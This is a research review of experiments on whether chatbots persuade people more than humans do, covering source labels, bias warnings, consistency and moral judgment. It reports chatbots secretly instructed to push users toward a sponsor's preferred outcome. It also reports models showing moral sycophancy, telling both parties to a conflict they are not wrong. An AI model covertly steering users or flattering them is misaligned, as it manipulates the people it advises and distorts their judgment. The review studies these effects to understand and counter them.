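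A chatbot might advise people on whether to move an elderly parent into a care home, under instructions from a chain of care homes to favour moving. Even if the chatbot has no motives of its own, it serves the chain's, so it isn't neutral. But it may still seem neutral to users who don't know about the chain. The argument that chatbots have a persuasive edge depends only on their seeming neutral, because listeners react to what they believe. Teng and colleagues' chatbot, which was secretly instructed to push ratings one way, had the same combination of properties.

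A source can be biased without having a motive or serving anyone else's, like a bathroom scale that reads two kilos too heavy. A model trained mostly on one side's writings could be biased in the same way. Listeners would have good reason to discount its answers, even if they were certain that nobody had meant to mislead them. Researchers often ask people about bias when the theory they are testing is about motives, so their results need careful reading.

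### Do people think models have no motives?

*Receptive to AI* (Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments with 2,116 people. Participants read an argument against their view on an issue such as universal healthcare or gun control. Everyone in a given experiment read the same text, but the researchers attributed it to an AI for some and to a human source for others.

In the first experiment, people rated the persuasive intent behind a message at 5.17 when they thought ChatGPT had written it and 5.59 when they thought another participant had. In the second, the ratings were 5.26 for ChatGPT and 6.54 for a human expert. In both experiments, people also saw ChatGPT as less biased and more informative than the human source.

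This supports a weaker premise than the one in the argument. People thought ChatGPT had less intent to persuade them, but their ratings were still above 5, too high to suggest they thought it had none. The gap was also three times as large for the expert as for the participant, so its size depends heavily on which human people have in mind. In the other two experiments, the human sources were a social media influencer and an advocacy group, both of which aim to influence people.

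The AI label made people say they were more receptive to the opposing view. In the experiment on gun control, it also made them feel slightly warmer towards the other side (40.5 compared with 36.0 on a feeling thermometer). Tormala's explanation, reported in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025), is that we assume a human opponent is uninformed, biased and out to win, so we dismiss what they say. But people can be receptive to a view without adopting it, and Lu and colleagues describe their evidence on attitude change as preliminary. People also thought the AI knew more, so its apparent lack of bias may not be what made them receptive.

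Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) expected a similar result in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, but participants who thought the chatbot was human rated it as clearly more neutral than those who knew it was an AI (d = 0.52). The participants were people in the US and UK with negative attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines, and each described a conspiracy theory they believed. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 then argued against the theory for three rounds. Some participants knew they were talking to an AI, while others thought their partner was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The second group also felt less pressure on their freedom to decide for themselves.

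Lu and colleagues' participants read a single message, whereas Ballot and colleagues' had to defend a belief they cared about against a machine that answered every objection. It is hard to see a machine as having no wish to persuade you while it is arguing with you. People who distrust vaccines may also be warier of technology companies than most people, though the researchers did not test this. The belief that machines are more neutral than people is too limited to give machines a general persuasive advantage.

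### When only the label changes

A source label is what researchers tell participants about who wrote a message. If people discount messages from machines less than messages from humans, the same message should persuade them more when it is labeled as written by AI.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested this with 955 people. Each described a conspiracy theory they believed or, if they had none, some other belief that most experts reject. GPT-4o then argued against the belief for two rounds, using facts and evidence. The researchers told some people they were talking to an AI and others that it was an expert. Confidence in the conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100, and in the other beliefs by about 5. Whether people were told it was an AI or an expert made no significant difference to either drop.

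The researchers report a Bayes factor of about 518,000 in favour of no effect. The data were that many times more probable under a statistical model that left out the label and the chatbot's conversational style than under one that included them. This figure overstates the certainty about the label, because the simpler model left out several effects at once and this kind of test favours simpler models. The deception was also imperfect. In comments afterwards, 45% of people in the expert group clearly described their partner as human and 21% suspected an AI. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

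A more serious problem is that the word "expert" suggests someone knowledgeable as well as human. People may have suspected a human of having an agenda but respected an expert's knowledge, and these two effects could have cancelled out. The experiment is therefore good evidence that GPT-4o can persuade people who don't think it's a machine, but weaker evidence that perceived neutrality adds nothing to its persuasiveness.

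In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy and attributed it to an expert AI model, a human policy expert or nobody. The messages moved people's views by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. Messages attributed to the AI moved them 1.0 point less than those attributed to the human, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 points less to 0.8 points more. Any persuasive advantage from the AI label was therefore probably less than a point.

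However, the researchers deliberately chose policies that people rarely discuss or fight about, such as whether colleges may pay student athletes. Few people would suspect a policy expert of having an agenda on that subject, so seeming neutral can't help much, and the human label was at little disadvantage.

Ballot and colleagues' results are worse for the argument. People who knew they were talking to an AI lost about 7 points of confidence in their conspiracy theory, while those who thought they were talking to a human lost about 13. But the researchers had removed 87 people from the human group for doubting that their partner was human, and made no matching exclusion in the AI group, so those left in the human group may have been more trusting. Including the 87 would shrink the human label's lead from about 6 points to 4 if they had changed as much as the AI group did, and to less than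 2 if they had not changed at all.

In a mediation analysis, Ballot and colleagues estimate that perceived neutrality accounted for 3.9 points of the human label's lead. Their results support the idea that seeming neutral makes a speaker more persuasive, but contradict the idea that machines seem more neutral than people. As is common in mediation analysis, cause and effect are hard to separate. People rated their partner's neutrality after the debate, so the ratings may partly reflect persuasion, since someone who has just changed their mind has a reason to think the other side argued fairly.

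Other research on labels has found mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one experiment in which people judged arguments with an AI label less persuasive, and another in which the label hardly mattered because the messages matched the reader's personality. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reports that an AI label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset this. In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, readers trusted texts with an AI label about as much as texts with no stated source. Much of this research asks people what they think of a message, and Gallegos and colleagues point out that such ratings don't reliably predict whether the message changes anyone's mind.

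AI labels can't explain why models beat expert debaters and canvassers, because Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants who was an AI, though some may have guessed. In the debates that Salvi and colleagues ran, about three quarters of the people who faced GPT-4 identified it as an AI. People who thought they had debated an AI also had 37% higher odds of greater agreement with their opponent. But they guessed after the debate, so losing the argument may have made them think they had faced an AI.

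### Warnings about bias and motives

Labeling a speaker as an AI or a human changes many beliefs about the speaker at once, including how much it knows, whether it has feelings and whether it can change its mind. A better test of perceived neutrality keeps the speaker the same and changes what people believe about its leanings.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, did this with 2,144 Americans. Each of them held an economic misconception, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Everyone knew that they were talking to ChatGPT, which had three rounds to win them over to the consensus among academic economists. Before the conversation, people saw one of four things, chosen at random:

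- a blank waiting screen
- a general warning that AI systems may be biased, without saying in which direction
- a warning that the model's training data favoured the party they opposed
- a similar warning, plus facts about the political donations and statements of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party

Everything in the last warning was true. Democrats saw Altman with Donald Trump, and Republicans saw him with Nancy Pelosi.

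Among people who saw the blank screen, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The warning about training data reduced this drop by 23%, to 0.93 points, and the one that included Altman reduced it by 28%, to 0.86 points. Of the people who had strongly agreed with the misconception, 34% reversed their view without a warning and 22% did so after the strongest warning.

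Both partisan warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than the general warning did. This suggests that people may care less about whether a speaker is neutral than about whether it sides with their opponents.

The 28% is only a rough estimate of how much perceived neutrality contributed. It may be too low, because only people who agreed with a misconception had the conversation, so regression to the mean probably accounts for some of the 1.20 points. If it accounts for 0.20, the strongest warning removed 0.34 of the remaining 1.00 points, or 34%. Some people may also have ignored or disbelieved the warning. The figure may instead be too high, because the warning made ChatGPT look like an opponent, not just less neutral. Even allowing for these uncertainties, most of the persuasion remained after the warning, so perceived neutrality was probably not the main reason for it.

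The experiment also cannot show that perceived neutrality gives models an advantage over people. A human economist would presumably also lose influence if listeners heard that she favoured the other party. DiGiuseppe and Robison mention an earlier experiment in which information about an American health-care law moved people by 3 points instead of 6 when it was presented uncivilly and the researchers had first strengthened people's party loyalties. But that treatment was very different from a warning about bias. Researchers would have to give the same warning about a human persuader and a model to measure any advantage.

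The transcripts suggest how the warnings worked. DiGiuseppe and Robison had a language model compare pairs of conversations and judge which participant was more argumentative and which more dismissive. People who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more, rather than giving up on the conversation or dismissing the evidence, much as Friestad and Wright's model predicts for people who recognise that they are being persuaded.

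Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, warned people about motives more directly, telling them that language models "can also have motives beyond just providing accurate information" and that someone can prompt a model to persuade or manipulate. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed either housing policy with GPT-4.1 or one of 15 political topics with xAI's Grok 4.5. The warning reduced the change in their views by 48% (95% confidence interval: 37% to 60%).

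This result looks much stronger than DiGiuseppe and Robison's 28% because it is a percentage of a smaller change. Without a warning, people moved 8.4 points out of 100 in the direction the model argued for, and the warning reduced that by about 2 points. DiGiuseppe and Robison's strongest warning reduced the change by 0.34 points on a scale with a range of 4 points, equivalent to 8.5 out of 100. The questions and scales were too different for either comparison to show which warning works better.

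The warning reduced persuasion, which fits the idea that people don't normally look for motives behind what a model writes. If they had already suspected the model of trying to persuade them, the warning should have made little difference, unless it reminded them of a suspicion they had forgotten. In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the model would take, but persuasion fell no more for them than for people who received only the general warning. People seem to have discounted only the conversation itself, since their trust in AI as a whole did not fall significantly.

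Orchinik and Rand also warned people that models make honest mistakes and may present information selectively. Either point could have made people more careful, even if they thought the model had no motives. Comparing this warning with one that mentioned only mistakes would show how much the reference to motives added.

The effect of knowing about a model's bias may also depend on when people learn of it. PsyPost describes an experiment in which about half of the people who talked to a biased model recognised the bias when the researchers asked them afterwards. The model had influenced them as much as it influenced those who didn't. They may have noticed too late to argue back, whereas a warning before the conversation gives people time to prepare. But people were not randomly assigned to notice the bias, so those who did may have differed from the others in many ways.

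### Arguing with something that can't be persuaded

The AI label did make a model more persuasive in experiments Tomaino ran with S. Jung on everyday questions, such as when to exercise. The model always took the side opposite the participant's, and people argued back less when they thought it was an AI.

In pilot studies, many participants said that AI is hard to persuade because it can't really hold an opinion or because its position is hard-coded. Tomaino and Jung think that people therefore see little point in answering its arguments, and that unanswered arguments have more effect.

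This explanation competes with the one based on neutrality, although both predict that people will resist a model less. Tomaino and Jung's explanation is that people stop arguing because they think they can't change the model's position, rather than relaxing because they think it has nothing to gain from them. People could therefore consider a model with a hard-coded position thoroughly partisan and still not bother to argue with it. Neutrality is also an unlikely explanation here because hardly anyone would suspect a fellow participant of having an ulterior motive for recommending evening exercise.

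But Tomaino and Jung's explanation is also incomplete. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning made people argue more with ChatGPT without giving them any reason to think it had become easier to persuade. So people must sometimes argue with a machine for other reasons, perhaps to defend their party or to satisfy themselves that they are right.

The experiments that changed only the label gave conflicting results:

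| Experiment | Subject | Human label | More persuasive label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomaino | Everyday opinions | Another participant | AI |
| Boissin and colleagues | Conspiracy theories and other doubtful beliefs | Expert | No significant difference |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Little-discussed policies | Policy expert | No significant difference |
| Ballot and colleagues | COVID-19 conspiracy theories | Student, journalist or trainee social worker | Human |

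One likely reason the findings conflict is that the studies compared AI with different kinds of people. People may see as little point in arguing with an expert as with a machine, in which case the labels that Boissin and colleagues used would not affect how much people argue. Another likely reason is that the studies covered different subjects. There are few facts about whether morning exercise is better for a particular person, so whether listeners are persuaded may depend mostly on their own counterarguments. When GPT-4o produces evidence against a conspiracy theory, the evidence may persuade listeners whether or not they argue.

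Neither reason explains Ballot and colleagues' result. Their human partners were not experts, and people who knew they were talking to an AI did not report arguing with it less. If anything, they reported arguing more, though the difference was not significant (p = 0.06). Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have grown warier of language models, and that this wariness matters more when the subject is their own health. That's plausible, but the experiments also differed in their participants, models and instructions. To find out whether the subject matters, researchers would have to vary both the subject and the human label within one experiment.

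### Motives on moral questions

Most of these experiments concern facts, policies or tastes. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) uses moral dilemmas that readers had sent to the Ethicist, an advice column in the *New York Times*, and compares GPT-4's advice with that of the columnist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Before seeing any advice, people preferred a human expert to an AI in 73% of cases. Other participants read both pieces of advice and chose the more useful one. They chose Appiah's in 53% of cases when they knew who had written each piece, and in 46% when they did not.

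People liked the advice slightly less when they knew a machine wrote it, whereas they should have liked it more if they valued a moral adviser for having no motives. This is only indirect evidence about persuasion, because people can find advice useful without changing their view of what is right. Appiah also has no obvious ulterior motive for advising strangers on how to treat their relatives, so GPT-4 had little to gain from seeming more neutral than him.

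The experiments by Krügel and colleagues, Landes and colleagues, and Tossell and colleagues measured moral judgments, and none found that people followed a machine's advice more than a human's. But they varied who the adviser was, not what the adviser seemed to want. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* varied both the source of the advice (a nurse, an AI nurse or ChatGPT) and its ideological slant in a morally sensitive scenario. A slant may well make people suspect a motive, but it also changes the advice itself.

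One of the 15 topics in Orchinik and Rand's second experiment comes close to morality: whether the country would have fewer problems if people put more emphasis on traditional family ties. With 1,216 people divided among the topics, only about 80 would have discussed this one, too few to tell whether the warning worked on it. No experiment so far seems to have varied the motives people see behind a moral argument and measured whether their moral judgment changed.

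Such an experiment could also separate the two explanations for a persuasive edge. Suppose each participant discusses the ethics of selling a kidney with a partner who defends the practice. A model writes all of the partner's replies, but half of the participants believe that their partner is a person. The researchers tell a third of each group nothing about the partner's interests, another third that nobody stands to gain from the conversation, and the rest that a company planning to trade in kidneys arranged it.

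If perceived neutrality explains the advantage, the AI label should make an argument more persuasive only when people are told nothing about the source's interests, because only then can they assume that a person has a motive and a machine doesn't. If the explanation is instead that people see no point in arguing with a machine, the label should help in all three cases.

Lacking a motive might also make a speaker less persuasive on moral questions. A woman who has given a kidney to a stranger has a personal interest in whether people approve of donors, and a listener could discount her argument for donating for that reason. But her sacrifice is also evidence that she believes what she says. A model has given up nothing and has no stake in the question, which makes it look impartial but may also make its moral arguments easier to ignore.

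## Consistency across a dialogue

Lyu and colleagues' other main reason for expecting language models to be good at moral persuasion is that the models argue consistently. But "consistent" can mean at least four things, and a chatbot can be consistent in some of these senses and not in others.

Suppose Nadia sees her friend Beth's husband on a dating app. She asks a chatbot whether to tell Beth, and it advises her to.

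- The chatbot is coherent if it doesn't contradict itself during the conversation. It would be incoherent to say that Beth has a right to know, and later that the marriage is none of Nadia's business.
- It is repeatable if it gives the same verdict when Nadia asks again tomorrow, or when a stranger describes the same situation in other words.
- It is principled if it applies the same principle to different cases. If Beth should know because people are entitled to the truth about their own marriages, then so should a man whose wife is on the app.
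- It is firm if it keeps to its verdict when Nadia objects without giving a new reason. If she mentions that Beth and her husband have an open marriage, it ought to reconsider.

A chatbot that chose its position by coin toss at the start of each conversation could defend it coherently and firmly, but its position wouldn't be repeatable across conversations. Repeatable behavior might also be unprincipled, as when a chatbot always agrees with the user.

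### Treating like cases alike

A principled persuader should have the greatest advantage in moral argument, because much of it consists of asking people to treat like cases alike. Suppose Nadia wants to keep quiet because the news would hurt Beth. The chatbot asks whether Nadia would want Beth to tell her if the news were about Nadia's own husband, and she says yes. To be consistent, Nadia now has to change her mind about Beth, change her mind about herself, or find a relevant difference between the cases, such as Beth having once said that she would rather not know. If Nadia can't find one, she has a reason to speak up that comes from her own judgment, which is harder to dismiss than a chatbot's opinion. Horne and colleagues changed people's minds in a similar way, by bringing two of each person's beliefs into conflict.

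The argument is less convincing if the chatbot has just said that a man in Beth's position is better off not knowing. Nadia's two judgments still conflict, whatever the chatbot says about the man. But making an exception for him suggests either that there is a relevant difference after all, or that the principle was only an excuse for the conclusion.

Applying a principle consistently can also make a persuader less convincing. For example, the principle that people are entitled to the truth about their marriages may imply that someone should tell a dying man about an affair that ended thirty years ago. A listener who finds that cruel may abandon the principle, as many of Horne and colleagues' participants did when a principle about saving lives seemed to require killing a patient. A persuader who quietly ignored such a case might be more convincing.

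Inconsistency also makes a chatbot less persuasive only if the user can see it. Nadia can notice if the chatbot contradicts itself or backs down in their conversation, but she can't see that it gave someone else the opposite advice yesterday.

### Opposite advice from one chatbot

An early experiment with ChatGPT shows that such hidden inconsistency may matter little. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl repeatedly asked it whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, varying the wording and starting a new conversation each time (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023). ChatGPT argued sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, and the researchers kept three answers on each side.

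A week later, they recruited 1,851 US residents and showed each person one of the six answers, along with either the switch or the footbridge dilemma. Some people read that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral advisor. As preregistered, the researchers analysed only the 767 people (41%) who could afterwards identify both the advisor and the advice.

On both dilemmas, people who had read an argument for the sacrifice were more likely to judge it right, whichever adviser the researchers had named. On the footbridge dilemma, the advice changed which side the majority took. About 80% of people said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. But the judgments they thought they would have made also varied with the advice they had read, so they underestimated its influence.

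Leaving out 59% of the participants probably makes the effect look larger than it would be among ordinary users, since people who remember advice probably paid attention to it. It could also bias the comparison if people who disagreed with the advice were more likely to misremember it, because those who remained would look more persuaded than they were.

Still, the experiment by Teng and colleagues suggests that a chatbot doesn't need to be repeatable to persuade. Their chatbot was designed to argue for leniency with strict people and for strictness with lenient ones, and it probably changed people's ratings at the time.

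Each person in these two experiments heard only one side, so neither experiment shows that inconsistency is harmless when people know about it. In Tossell and colleagues' experiment, military cadets heard both sides from the same assistant. Nearly all who changed their answer after its first recommendation changed it again after the second. But no cadet had an assistant that stuck to one view, so we can't tell whether the visible inconsistency made the assistant less persuasive.

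### The same dilemma in other words

Newer models give fairly repeatable answers to short dilemmas. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 100 scenarios. Ten of the scenarios came in two wordings, and every model gave the same yes-or-no verdict on both wordings for at least nine of the ten. With so few pairs, the true rate could be well below 90%. When Madur asked each question three times in the same words, no model's verdict varied on more than 7 of the 100 scenarios.

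*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four slightly older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe an everyday conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models judged who was to blame. Small edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of the verdicts. This is no more than chance would produce, because verdicts also changed on 4% to 13% of unedited posts when the models judged them again. Rewriting the story from another point of view, such as the third person, altered 24.3% of the verdicts.

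The form of the question affected the verdicts more than anything in the story did. Researchers can ask for the verdict before or after the explanation, and can put their instructions in the user's message or in a separate one. Verdicts under different arrangements matched only 67.6% of the time, and only 35.7% stayed the same across all three arrangements tested. In one arrangement, however, the models gave free-form advice, which another model then sorted into five categories. Two people who sorted a sample of this advice agreed with each other only 66% of the time, so some of the apparent inconsistency probably comes from the sorting.

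Nadia might therefore get one verdict if she asks whether she is wrong to keep quiet, and another if she tells the story as if it happened to two other people. She would have no reason to suspect this unless she tried both.

### Siding with both parties

Whether models treat like cases alike is harder to test, because researchers have to decide which cases are alike. Madur wrote ten scenarios in three versions each, changing only details such as a person's nationality, religion or age. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave differing verdicts on three of the ten and GPT-5.5 on two. With extended reasoning turned on, each did so on only one. Some of the changed details, such as age or a criminal record, can be morally relevant, so a different verdict isn't always unprincipled.

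A more demanding test has each party to a conflict describe it to the model. Suppose Nadia tells Beth something that Beth considers interference, and Beth stops speaking to her. Nadia asks a chatbot whether she was wrong to tell Beth, and it says no. Beth asks whether she is wrong to cut Nadia off, and it also says no. Researchers call this tendency to take the user's side in a moral conflict, whichever side that is, moral sycophancy.

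*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' verdicts on a conflict depend on who tells the story. It used 1,591 conflicts from a Reddit forum that had judged the poster not at fault. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each story from the other party's point of view, then asked 11 models to judge the narrator of each version "wrong" or "not wrong". On average, the models told both parties that they were not wrong in 48% of conflicts. The rate was 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 22% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-4o and 68% for Llama-3-8B, a small open model.

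Those rates come from the programming interfaces that developers use, whereas most people use an app or website. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, compared the two with 1,000 of the conflicts and newer models:

| Model | Sided with both parties in the consumer version | Sided with both through the programming interface |
|---|---|---|
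| ChatGPT-5.3 | 45% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43% | 82% |

Three of the four models were about twice as likely to side with both parties in the version the public uses. Companies may add instructions to that version that make the chatbot warmer, but Klem and Peters could not test this explanation, and DeepSeek showed the opposite pattern.

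These figures probably overstate the problem. The models had only two labels to choose from, so a model that would have blamed nobody gets the same score as one that flatters everybody. The rewritten stories also changed more than the perspective. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026) audited the test and found that 52% of the rewritten stories had lost important details. Using only the faithful ones lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points. Two friends might well take opposite sides too, if one heard only Nadia's account and the other only Beth's.

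But not all of this tendency to side with both parties is an artifact, and it doesn't come from random answers. Klem and Peters ran every conflict three times in the consumer versions, and in 91% of cases the result was the same each time. A model can therefore give repeatable answers while failing to apply one standard to both parties. Training can also make verdicts more stable without fixing this failure. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a model learned to stick to its verdict when researchers reordered the options, but it still sided with both parties in 44.0% of conflicts, compared with 45.3% before the training.

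A model that agrees with everyone will seldom talk anyone out of a moral view, but it can make people surer of the view they already have. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which people became less willing to take responsibility or apologise after a model validated their actions. If Nadia and Beth both consult such a model, it could widen their disagreement, and neither would find its advice inconsistent.

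### Holding a position under pressure

Models also differ greatly in how readily they change a decision when challenged. In *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (Huang, Pi and Mougan, 2024), one model tried to talk another out of its decision on ambiguous dilemmas. The two most easily persuaded models, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, changed almost half of their decisions. The researchers tested only one pair of models on clear-cut dilemmas, and persuasion had hardly any effect there.

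In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) found that models hold their positions more firmly when the proposed view is further from their own. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer 78 dilemmas on a seven-point scale. They then showed each model its earlier answer and an argument for a different one. When the argument was for a position up to two steps away, the models closed 30% to 50% of the gap. When it was four or more steps away, they closed only 7% to 24%. In 157 attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never adopted a position that distant.

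Wang and Koch conclude that models accommodate nearby views and resist distant ones, but a distant view may move a model about as many points as a nearby one. Closing 30% to 50% of a two-step gap means moving 0.6 to 1.0 points, while closing 7% to 24% of a five-step gap means moving 0.35 to 1.2 points.

The order in which models speak also affects their verdicts. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025), pairs of models discussed 1,000 of the most disputed posts from the Reddit forum. When both gave a verdict before seeing the other's, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed on 339 posts. Claude then changed its verdict on 282 of them (83%), and GPT-4.1 on 31 (9%). But when the models took turns, so that the later speaker saw the other's verdict before giving its own, GPT-4.1 was highly inclined to agree.

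An objection doesn't always cause the change of verdict that follows it. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) compares what happens after a user disagrees with what happens after a neutral remark. Partway through its training, the open model OLMo-3 7B had an average probability of 0.46 of abandoning its verdict after the neutral remark alone. Finished products are probably steadier, but researchers still need the neutral remark as a control.

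Yielding to a user's objection isn't always a mistake. *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026) tested models that judge images as well as text. When a user contradicted the models, their accuracy fell on one set of moral questions but often rose on another.

It is unclear how much firmness helps a persuader. A model that gives in to a user's first objection has stopped trying to persuade them, but one that never concedes a point may seem not to be listening, although people may also argue less with a machine they think they can't persuade.

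### Models debating each other

If consistency helps a model persuade, a model might be more persuasive when it argues for the view it would have given anyway. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested this with four models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. They asked each model 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, five times each, and took its most common answer as its prior stance. They also reworded the questions and discarded any on which at least one model changed its answer, which left 145.

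The test first discarded every question on which a model wavered, which makes the models look more principled than they are. On the 145 questions that remained, they looked principled, for instance favouring the law whenever obeying it conflicted with keeping a promise.

The models then debated each other for three rounds, each arguing both sides of every question. They won more often when defending their prior stance. The only judge was another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the result doesn't show that people would find these arguments more persuasive.

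Models won more often when they argued for their prior stance, but their arguments for it may not have been better. In this format, the judge chose the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, whoever was debating and however they argued. Language models often have similar views, so the judge probably already favoured the side that matched a debater's prior stance. This reading is supported by GPT-5's comparisons of individual arguments by the same model, in which it rated those against the model's prior stance as clearer and more relevant. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, but they doubt whether this idea from human psychology applies to machines. A simpler explanation is that the models argued at least as well against their prior stance, but lost more often because the judge disagreed with that side.

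A model's prior stance is also easy to change. When Carro and colleagues described the judge as someone who disagreed with a model's stance, the model often chose to defend the judge's side instead. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that assigning models a personality or political ideology changed both their first positions and the outcomes of debates about 131 relationship dilemmas.

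The experiments by Lyu and colleagues give some reason to doubt that a model must argue for its prior stance to persuade people. Their deontological and utilitarian models gave opposite advice on the same dilemmas, and both influenced people. If both ran on the same underlying system, at least one must have argued against the verdict the system would otherwise have given.

### An experiment on consistency

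None of these experiments, including those by Lyu and colleagues, varied how consistent an adviser was and measured how much people's views changed. They therefore leave untested the assumption that consistency gives models an advantage.

Nadia's dilemma could provide a test. People would rate how wrong it is for her to keep quiet, from 0 to 100, and then spend ten minutes discussing it with a chatbot that argues she should tell Beth. Halfway through, the chatbot would bring up a man whose wife is on the same app. A computer would randomly assign each person to one of these versions:

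1. The chatbot says that someone should tell the man too, for the same reason.
2. It says that nobody should tell him, and gives no reason for the difference.
3. It agrees that someone should tell him, but drops its advice about Beth at the person's first objection and takes it up again a few minutes later.
4. It discusses both cases without taking a side.

Comparing the first version with the second would show whether being principled helps, and comparing it with the third would show whether being firm and coherent does. The fourth controls for the effect of thinking about the dilemma. Messages in all four would need the same length and number of factual claims, since either may affect persuasion on its own. The inconsistency should be easy to produce, since in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) a model with a strongly sycophantic persona sided with both parties in 63% of the conflicts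 from Cheng and colleagues' test.

Afterwards, people would rate Nadia's silence again and also rate a case the chatbot had not mentioned, such as whether to tell a friend that her business partner is stealing from her. The new case would show whether they had adopted the principle or only the verdict. The researchers should also ask whether people noticed any inconsistency, because the study can't show whether people mind an inconsistency they didn't notice.

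The experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups, researchers need roughly this many people in each:

n = 16 ÷ d²

If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points and being principled adds 3 points, Cohen's d is 0.12, and a study needs about 1,100 people per group to detect the difference.

Even if consistency clearly helps persuasion, it would explain any advantage models have over human persuaders only if humans lose influence by being less consistent. Researchers could test this by having human debaters argue Nadia's case, counting their inconsistencies, and then giving some of them a script that removes those inconsistencies.

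A further group could read a conversation in which the chatbot had advised someone else in Nadia's position to keep quiet, and then talk to the chatbot themselves. If they changed their views much less than the other groups, that would suggest ChatGPT's contradictory advice in 2022 persuaded Krügel and colleagues' participants partly because none of them saw both answers.

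## Emotion and distrust of machine morality

Two arguments suggest that machines would be poor moral persuaders. The first is that moral arguments from a machine would not move people who see it as unable to feel. The second is that people who distrust machines on moral matters would ignore their advice, even when it is good.

Each argument depends on an unstated premise. The argument about emotion holds only if people must believe a speaker feels something before the speaker's words can make them feel anything. The argument about trust holds only if advice from a distrusted adviser has no effect. Psychologists have good evidence that people see machines as unfeeling and distrust their morality, but the unstated premises are much more doubtful.

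### What people think machines lack

People can't observe other minds directly, so they infer what others think and feel. Psychologists call this mind perception and divide it into two dimensions. Agency is the capacity to think, plan and carry out intentions. Experience is the capacity to feel emotions and sensations, such as fear and pain.

In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) gave 240 people in the US and Canada a scenario about parole. Some read that a panel of experts and community representatives would decide which prisoners to release, and others that a supercomputer called CompNet would. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated CompNet 2.73 for agency and 1.20 for experience, and the panel 3.88 for agency and 3.70 for experience.

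People also found it less acceptable for CompNet to make the decision. The same was true in experiments on driving, surgery and war, again on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Decision | Outcome | Acceptable for a machine | Acceptable for a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | Not stated | 2.80 | 4.33 |
| Parole | Not stated | 1.80 | 3.42 |
| Risky surgery on an injured child | The child dies | 1.91 | 2.81 |
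| Risky surgery on an injured child | The child recovers | 2.71 | 3.43 |
| Missile strike on a terrorist | Four children die | 1.69 | 2.97 |

Fear of bad decisions can't be the whole explanation, because people still preferred the doctor when the surgery succeeded.

Bigman and Gray attribute the aversion partly to the machine's apparent lack of a mind, but their evidence that its apparent inability to feel matters most is mixed. In a mediation analysis of the missile strike, perceived experience explained about four times as much of the gap as perceived agency did. For parole, agency explained more than experience, although participants had read that victims' emotional testimony was important to such decisions. For the successful surgery, only agency had a significant effect.

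Bigman and Gray also tried to make a machine seem more capable of feeling. People listened to a recording of HealthComp, the computer from the surgery story, which either said in a flat voice that it had no emotions or said in an expressive voice that it did. The expressive version raised ratings of its capacity to feel from 1.14 to 1.95 out of 5, but made no significant difference to whether people thought it should decide. Bigman and Gray suggest that a machine that claims to have feelings may be unsettling. But the low rating also means that most listeners weren't convinced HealthComp had feelings, so the experiment doesn't show how people would treat a machine they believed could feel.

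### Deciding and advising

A persuader leaves the decision to the listener, and people object much less to machines in that role. Bigman and Gray asked 100 people who should decide on the child's surgery. Four chose HealthComp and 32 chose the doctor alone. The other 64 wanted the doctor to decide after hearing HealthComp's recommendation, so most of those who didn't want a machine to make the moral decision were willing to let it influence the decision.

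Proof of skill can overcome the objection to machines deciding. When HealthComp and the doctor both had a success rate of 75%, 7% of people chose HealthComp, compared with 72% when HealthComp's rate was 95%. But the comparison had to be obvious. When each person rated only one of the two, the higher success rate made no significant difference.

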